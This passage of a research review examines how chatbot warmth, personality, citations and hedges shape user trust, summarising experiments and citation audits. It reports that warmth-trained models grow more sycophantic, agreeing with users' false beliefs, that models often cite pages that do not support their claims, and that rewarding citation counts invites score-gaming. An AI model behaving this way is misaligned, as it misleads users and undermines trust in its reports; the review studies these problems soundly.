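The studies also cover few topics. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's result for false information rests on two claims. If the one about urine therapy happens to look especially odd in an article, that alone could explain a good part of the result. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, since they would all rate the same two claims. Anderl and colleagues used six topics in their first experiment and four in their second, while Greussing and colleagues used one.

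In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 16 people ask GPT-4 health questions through a text chat, a smart speaker and a simple talking robot. Participants could ask follow-up questions. They trusted the information from the text chat more than the information from the robot, but there was no significant difference between the text chat and the speaker. This suggests that making a machine more like a person doesn't always make people believe it more. In interviews, participants said that they were used to text and liked being able to reread it. The robot was home-made and didn't move, so a better one might have earned more trust. The study didn't include an ordinary web page for comparison or test whether people noticed errors.

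### Warmth and personality

Chatbots can also differ in manner while using the same chat window. Yazan and colleagues compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one in the experiment in which they logged participants' web visits. The experiment was closer to real use, since participants could look answers up and message the chatbot. Half of them used each version. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's prepared answers. The rewritten answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

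Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's (p = 0.030). The estimated odds of agreeing roughly doubled, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to nearly a fourfold one. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people opened web pages or sent the chatbot a message.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large. The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose by a factor of about 1.9, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

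The warm chatbot's users agreed with it more, but they weren't significantly less accurate when it was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.66, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

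The researchers describe the influence of warmth as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they decided what to trust. This is weak evidence, since people leave many things out of a short written answer. Four of the seven counted the warmth against the chatbot, including one who said it was often wrong despite its cheerful manner.

A friendly greeting affects how warm an AI agent seems much more than whether people rely on it. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with an AI agent. They saw the question and the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I believe it's", but not its answer, and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. Because the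 answers were hidden, the game couldn't test whether greetings affect how well people spot wrong ones.

Perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth did. Reliance differed by about 30% between participants who saw the greeting agent as most competent and those who saw it as least competent. This is a correlation, however, and the greeting itself raised competence ratings by only 8%. Speaking in the first person doesn't always increase reliance either. Zhou and colleagues cite a medical study in which people relied less on hedged answers when the hedge contained a personal pronoun.

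In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite answers about a trip to Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and a film's plot as people with different personalities might write them. They showed screenshots to 190 participants, who rated the credibility of the information from 1 to 7.

| Trait | High version | Low version |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
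| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |

All the differences except the one for openness were significant. Careful and kind chatbots were more credible, but outgoing and enthusiastic ones were less credible, which the researchers had not expected. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot was kind but also enthusiastic, using emojis and exclamation marks. If its enthusiasm offset some of the effect of its kindness, a calmer but still warm chatbot might have had a larger effect on agreement.

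The large result for conscientiousness partly reflects differences in content. The conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and times, while the careless one said to boil the spaghetti until it was "not crunchy". Participants rated completeness as part of credibility, and the conscientious recipe was more complete. Byeon and colleagues found that length did not predict credibility, but adjusting for word count doesn't remove differences in content.

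People who use ChatGPT a lot also tend to see it as more human-like. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 people in the US: 113 who used both ChatGPT and Google every day, and 60 who used only Google daily. The daily ChatGPT users rated it higher for human-like qualities (3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.03) and for trustworthiness (4.30 and 3.47). They were also more willing to say they would prefer ChatGPT for being human-like even if its information was incorrect or misleading (3.52 and 2.72). The survey can't show whether human-likeness led to trust, trust led to use, or use made ChatGPT seem more human.

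### When warmth changes the answer

The format experiments and the warm-chatbot experiment deliberately kept the facts the same, but training a model to be warmer may also change the facts in its answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the models' replies to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten pairs, then gave the original and warm versions of each model the same factual and medical questions.

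The warm versions made more mistakes. Their error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 4.9 points higher on trivia, and 7.43 points higher on average across four sets of questions. These increases are considerable, since the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Its abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the earlier version's average on plain questions and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

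The difference grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added an expression of sadness to the question, and to 11 points when they added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is called sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also soften difficult truths to protect a relationship, and the models may have learned this habit along with the warm style.

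Several checks suggest that warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the extra errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who looked only at such tests could therefore miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

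The study shows that making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but it doesn't show that this loss is unavoidable. All five models date from 2024, and current models may handle the trade-off better. The researchers also trained the models only for warmth, whereas a developer could reward warmth and accuracy together.

An over-reliance rate would not show this kind of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users accept half of those, or 10. After training for warmth, it gets 28 wrong, an increase close to the one Ibrahim and colleagues measured on medical questions. If users still accept half of the wrong answers, their over-reliance rate stays at 50%, but they now accept 14 false answers. If the warmer manner also makes them more likely to agree, they accept even more.

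## Do citations lead people to check, or only to trust?

Citations tend to make people trust an answer more, but most people never open them. When the answer is wrong but the linked sources are good, the minority who open them get more questions right. How much a citation helps therefore depends on the quality of the source and on whether the reader opens it.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation in a chat answer is a link, often shown as a small number, to a web page given as evidence for a sentence. Chatbots with web search usually produce citations through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software runs a search and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with markers pointing to those pages. It still writes by predicting words, so it can cite a real page for a claim that doesn't appear there.

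Suppose a chatbot writes that adults need a tetanus booster every five years and adds a link. The link may not work, because the model made up the address or the owner took the page down. It may lead to a page about vaccinating dogs. Or it may lead to a health agency's page on adult vaccines, which recommends a booster every ten years. Anyone who opens the link will notice the first two problems almost at once, but has to read the page to notice the third.

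The third problem is by far the most common. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which run many web searches and then write a report. For each cited claim, they fetched the page and had another LLM judge whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

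When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine many pages.

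A claim marked unsupported may still be true, because the judging model also used that label when the page didn't mention the claim or when the verdict was uncertain. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover.

Other audits also found many citations that didn't fully support the answer, though their figures aren't directly comparable because they used different questions and units. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models on biomedical research questions. Almost all the papers they cited existed, but one model, GLM-5.1, made up identifiers, mostly for clinical trials. The start-up Oumi checked the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists judged answers about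 the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

| Audit | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | claims with a citation, 11 commercial models | pages supported 39–77%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations to real papers | 37% full support, 47% partial, 16% none |
| Oumi | correct AI Overviews, with Gemini 3 | linked pages did not fully support 56% |
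| EBU | more than 3,000 news answers | about a third had serious sourcing problems |

Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews shows that answers can become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

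A single score may also not show how much of an answer has no citation. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to. In its example, four of seven citations do, so accuracy is 57%. The answer could have correctly cited its sources in ten places but did so in only four, so its citation thoroughness is 40%. A model could score 100% for accuracy by citing only its safest claim. Most search products do add links to most answers. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions, only 7.3% of the products' answers had none.

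### References in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether adding references to a text changes how much people trust it. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine searches. Five searches were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The other four were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the effects of climate change.

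The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. One saw the plain AI answer. Another saw the same text laid out as a traditional Google result and was told that AI had not created it. Each of the other four saw the AI answer with one addition: clickable references, coloured highlighting of more and less certain statements, a line giving the percentage of users who found such answers helpful, or an introduction to how AI search works. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

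| Compared with the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share | Seconds per page | Clicks per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional search result | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 | −0.57 |
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 | +0.33 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 | −0.41 |
| Social feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 | −0.43 |
| Introduction to AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 | −0.44 |

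People trusted the AI answer slightly less than the traditional result, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Each person rated nine answers, and the main analysis treated all 44,343 ratings as independent. When Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled participants' group labels, a difference in trust this large often appeared by chance (p = 0.272). The same test gave stronger evidence for the difference in willingness to share (p = 0.024) and for the effect of references on trust (p = 0.030), although references raised trust by only about one-eleventh of a point on average.

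Invalid references raised trust about as much as valid ones. Each person in the references group saw some answers with only valid links and some in which Li and Aral had replaced one link. In five of the seven searches used for this comparison, the replacement was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. The bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. People who didn't click had little chance of noticing that a link was broken. Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, so they didn't test whether a list of entirely invented references would be just as convincing.

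This comparison excludes the other two searches because Google's own answers already had faulty references. The answer on fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing trust in a false answer, and the source's title alone could have alerted readers to the mistake. However, it is only one answer, and the rest of it may have been sound.

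Highlighting lowered trust, and lowered it more when it marked only uncertain statements than when it marked certain ones as well. The social feedback was a random percentage, and trust was 0.21 points lower when that percentage was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. The introduction to the strengths and weaknesses of AI search, adapted from Google's description, did not change trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, who presumably learned the most from it.

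The time and click data are weak evidence about checking. People spent about six seconds longer on pages with references, but those pages also had more to look at. The researchers counted every click on the page, including those used to fill in the ratings, so the extra third of a click doesn't measure how many links people opened. Most of the extra time came in the first three searches. People trusted their first answer about as much when it contained a bad link as when it didn't.

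Li and Aral also found that people who had more trust in an answer clicked more and spent less time on the page, and they suggest that trust may make people less critical. People spent most of a minute on the page, and each additional point of trust was associated with 1.1 fewer seconds. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time, so it is a very weak predictor of how long any particular person will spend there.

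### Random citations and hovering

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), about 300 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came from GPT-4, were cut to three sentences and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, which the researchers took from the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random citations, taken from earlier participants' questions. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

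Ding and colleagues' data suggest that relevant citations raised trust and that random ones raised it less, if at all. They conclude that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their data support this less clearly than the overall effect. In their regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random citations lowered it by 0.27 compared with relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. Individual ratings varied by more than two points, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

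Participants rarely checked citations. The website showed a citation's address when they hovered over its number, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). The address could show that a source was off topic, but not whether the page supported the answer. Some hovers may have been accidental, which would help explain why 59 of the 101 participants with five citations hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 with one.

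Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. The researchers explain this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer watching them. On this view, people checked because they already had doubts. But they rated their trust after reading the answer, so some may have become doubtful only when they saw a strange web address. Checking a random citation had no detectable effect on trust in later answers, so any doubts this raised don't seem to have lasted.

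For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people and watched them use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they needed to check the citations. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so they could notice when Copilot had misread a source but not when the source itself was wrong.

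### Votes for answers with more citations

Users also tend to choose answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better reply. The study estimated how features of the replies were related to winning, and the coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. This means that a reply one unit ahead on the study's normalised citation scale would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal reply.

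For about 800 conversations, an LLM checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Voters favored replies with supporting citations and replies with irrelevant ones almost equally (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). Reply length, rather than the appeal of irrelevant links, may explain this, because longer replies also won more often and a reply that makes many claims has room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational.

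Researchers voted differently on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. In *SciArena* (2025), the number of citations hardly mattered (0.039), but supporting citations helped a reply (0.155) and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it (−0.154). The first voters were 102 researchers who had published at least two papers and received an hour of training. They probably recognised some of the papers and may have noticed a misplaced one without opening it, which ordinary users asking about an unfamiliar subject can't do.

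These preferences matter beyond the websites because developers use human judgments to train models. If raters reward citations whether or not the citations support the claims, the easiest way for a model to score well is to add more of them.

### Sources on questions with a known answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues measured how often people accepted answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, which none of the studies above did. Their experiment used a fictional LLM called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanation was a paragraph of supporting details, unlike the general introduction to AI search that Li and Aral tested.

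| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Rated justification of wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 2.81 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 5.51 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). People were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw sources without explanations, but they still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

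With a more accurate model, people would do better with an explanation and sources than with sources alone. Suppose Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would have scored about 74% with an explanation and sources and 69% with sources alone, because the explanation would have led them to accept more of the right answers. On these figures, adding the explanation improves scores once the model is right more than about 57% of the time. The exact threshold isn't reliable, because people might become more or less trusting as a model improved.

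People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself: 69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, and those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

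### What could reconcile the results

One difference is that Li and Aral, like Ding and colleagues, collected only ratings, while Kim and colleagues also recorded participants' answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised the rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 but lowered acceptance by 10 percentage points. A person can appreciate having sources and then use them to reject the answer, so the higher trust ratings in the other two experiments don't prove that references made people more gullible.

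The effect of citations may also depend on the topic, though the evidence is inconsistent. A reader can check the population of Brazil by opening one page, but can't settle whether gun control reduces crime that way. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants chose the more trustworthy of two responses, and naming the source strongly affected their choices for factual or technical questions but had little effect for subjective ones. By contrast, references in Li and Aral's experiment significantly raised trust for only three of the nine searches, on inflation, AI and jobs, and civilian oversight of the police. They had no significant effect for vaccines or climate change, where the facts are easier to look up. People already trusted the climate answer more than any other, which may have left less room for references to raise trust.

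Accuracy may depend more on whether people opened the links. When Kim and colleagues' participants were given sources, they clicked on at least one about 26% of the time. When Theta was wrong, participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly if they clicked, 24.2% if they didn't, and 19.5% if they had no sources. Those who clicked also did better when Theta was right (81.7%, compared with 74.8% for those who didn't), and took about a minute longer. However, participants chose whether to click, so more careful people may have both clicked more and answered better.

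Clicking also doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit. In three-quarters of the cases where Theta was wrong and offered sources, people didn't click on any, yet they still did slightly better than without sources. If clickers and non-clickers were otherwise alike, these cases account for about two-fifths of the total improvement. Seeing the web addresses may have encouraged people to think again, or the small difference may be partly chance.

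How often people check sources also depends on the setting. In the same researchers' earlier interview study, participants thought aloud on a video call and checked sources about 64% of the time when they were available. Being watched probably made them more diligent. The online figure may be closer to everyday use, although someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to check than someone paid a fixed fee to answer trivia.

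The links also differed in quality. Kim and colleagues took theirs from the search engine Perplexity and found them all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, people who opened a source could often find the right answer. Ding and colleagues' random citations could at most warn people that something was wrong. The audits suggest that real chatbots often attach relevant pages to claims those pages don't support, so Kim and colleagues' setup is less artificial than it may seem. But many of these unsupported claims are true. A user who checks one of the correct AI Overviews that Oumi counted as unsupported may find no evidence for it and reject a right answer.

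An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people right and wrong answers that cite supporting pages, relevant pages that don't support the answer, irrelevant pages, or nothing. Participants would rate their trust and give a final answer, and the researchers would record which pages they opened. The researchers could also require a random half of participants to open a source before answering, to separate the effect of checking from differences between people who choose to check and people who don't.

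### Linking each claim to a passage

When an answer ends with a list of links, readers have to guess which link belongs to which claim, open it, and find the relevant sentence on a page that may be very long. Some systems now link each claim to a specific passage. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic offers developers a tool that returns the exact passage of the source document behind each citation.

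*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot whose citations opened a floating window with the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim about a data set. In one online experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either no explanation or the program code, which contains much the same evidence but is hard for most people to read.

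Ratings moved in the right direction for both kinds of claim, which they didn't do when Kim and colleagues added ordinary links. This is some evidence that making citations easier to check can help people use them to spot errors, rather than just as a general sign of credibility. However, the data-analysis chatbot had an advantage because its evidence was the calculation that produced the claim, whereas a web page may be outdated or wrong, or may disagree with other pages.

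The type of evidence matters, as well as how close it is to the claim. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking answers that an AI system had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and an explanation written by an LLM. The explanations let people judge answers quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. This problem appeared to be worse for complex answers. A passage gives the reader something to compare with the claim, but an explanation comes from the same kind of model as the answer and may repeat the same mistake.

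Passages can also mislead readers, because the system selects which one to show. A sentence from a medical study may support a claim word for word, while the next sentence limits it to children. Highlighting the passage within the full document would let readers see the surrounding text, though this would give them a little more to read.

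## What happens when the interface shows how sure the model is?

People are less willing to accept an answer that comes with a sign of doubt, whether the answer is right or wrong. This helps them avoid errors if the signs appear mostly on wrong answers or lead people to look for other evidence. Models can produce signs of doubt related to their accuracy, but many do this poorly unless someone tells them to express doubt.

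### Kinds of confidence cue

Some confidence cues are deliberate, such as hedges ("probably", "I'm not sure, but"), percentages, or colour on the parts of an answer that the model is least sure about. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people found words more intuitive than numbers, which even experts often misread. But words are less precise than numbers, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

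Readers also infer confidence from unintended cues, such as an answer's length, its assured tone, or certain-sounding wording in the reasoning that some models display. Even the absence of a hedge can be a cue. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people played a trivia game much like the one in *REL-A.I*, again without seeing the AI agent's answers. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time, whether its reply began with an expression of certainty or a plain "The answer is". When the reply began with a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

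### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. People take "very likely" to mean about 85% on average, according to a table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled from psychology studies. If a chatbot marks 50 answers "very likely", readers will expect about 43 to be right. If only 30 (60%) are right, the chatbot is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

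The usual score for a whole set of answers is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose the chatbot marks another 50 answers "I'm not sure", which readers take to mean a 40% chance of being right, and 20 of them are right. The gap in this group is zero, so the ECE across both groups is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125.

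A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a cue is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time could attach "60% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that label to find the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, often with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, 30 of the 50 right answers and 20 of the 50 wrong ones are marked "very likely", which gives an AUC of 0.60.

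Both scores apply to readers as well as to models. Researchers can estimate a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. This estimate may be well calibrated even if the text gives no sign of how confident the model is. A model might give its chosen answer a probability of 46% and then explain it so confidently that readers think it is 95% likely to be correct.

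### What readers infer from an ordinary explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between models' internal confidence and readers' confidence in the models' answers. In the first of two experiments, 122 people saw questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

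The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers' estimates of whether answers were right had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, and readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' explanations conveyed little of the internal information about which answers were doubtful.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also varied in length, from a bare statement of about nine words to a long version that typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, but also when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the bare statements).

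The researchers had spread the three kinds of wording evenly over the questions, regardless of the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that matches this confidence, they kept only the responses where the two happened to match. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

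However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to choose a better one. Outside an experiment, people could look the answer up.

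This analysis may understate the value of honest hedges, because no participant used a system that consistently hedged honestly. Zhou and colleagues tested such a system in a longer version of their game, with 50 rounds and feedback after each. When the agent hedged only on wrong answers and sounded certain only on right ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time and were almost perfect after about 20 rounds.

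A second group saw five wrong answers worded with certainty during the first 20 rounds. Even after the wording became reliable, these players made the right decision only 86% of the time. A third group saw five right answers worded with hedges instead, and its rate of right decisions recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence therefore seems to do more lasting damage than early underconfidence. Each group had only 25 people. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, so ordinary users might learn more slowly.

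### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim and colleagues tested hedges in a more realistic setting, a year before the Theta experiment. They gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory. Three groups saw answers that were presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine and were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

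One of the AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers each person saw began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

| Group | Agreed with AI | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
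|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

For the group without AI, the first three columns show how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The paper concludes that the wording of a hedge matters, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's own limits (20.7%, compared with 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal ones more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

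Over-reliance fell from 67.0% to 52.2% with first-person hedges, while under-reliance stayed at about 10%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the results for agreement and accuracy. Within each group, people rejected hedged right answers more often than unhedged ones. The group that saw impersonal hedges rejected 16.9% of the hedged right answers and 5.2% of the unhedged ones. The difference was smaller in the first-person group, at about 11% and 7%.

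First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. A company that judges its chatbot by how often users return might therefore remove the hedges that seemed to help users most.

### Why a random cue can still help

If people respond only to a cue, a cue that is unrelated to accuracy can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose they accept 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in Zhou and colleagues' game. Each additional percentage point of answers that carry a hedge then lowers acceptance by 0.8 points. Their discernment is therefore

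0.8 × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

If the chatbot hedges on half of its wrong answers and half of its right ones, discernment is zero. Hedging more often on both would make people more suspicious of all its answers, and hedging less often would make them more trusting. If it hedges on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, discernment is 32 points. If it hedges more often on right answers than on wrong ones, discernment is negative and the hedges mislead people.

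In Kim and colleagues' experiment, random hedges raised discernment from 21.5 to 38 points, apparently because they prompted people to look for evidence elsewhere, and that evidence was related to accuracy. People reported searching the web themselves 34% of the time when an answer had a first-person hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. They also said less often that they had based their final answer on the AI's.

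Occasional hedges may make people more careful in general, even with unhedged answers. In the group that saw first-person hedges, accuracy was almost the same when the answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it was not (73.6%). Both figures were well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges.

The experiment's design also favoured hedges. The AI was right half the time, while people without it were right about three-quarters of the time, so most things that made people rely on it less would have improved their accuracy. The questions were also yes-or-no, so rejecting a wrong answer left only the right one, unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice questions.

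In a small pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park examined whether hedges make people check answers. Six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer cited a source that either supported it or was clearly unrelated. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. When they opened it, they adopted about 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

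| Citation | Answers adopted with a hedge | Answers adopted without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Unrelated | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that hedges lower adoption more when the citation is unrelated. But each figure in the table comes from 60 answers, so the difference between the two reductions is only about two answers. The study also doesn't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether checking reduced over-reliance. The large difference in how often people opened sources is the most interesting result, but it needs testing with many more than six people.

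### Scores, diagrams and coloured words

A single hedge applies to a whole answer, even if only one date in it is doubtful. More detailed cues could show readers which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, using answers that were wrong half the time.

Every group saw the same answers, but the display of uncertainty differed. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. A third saw red shading on the words the model was less sure of, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

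| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Bar for whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
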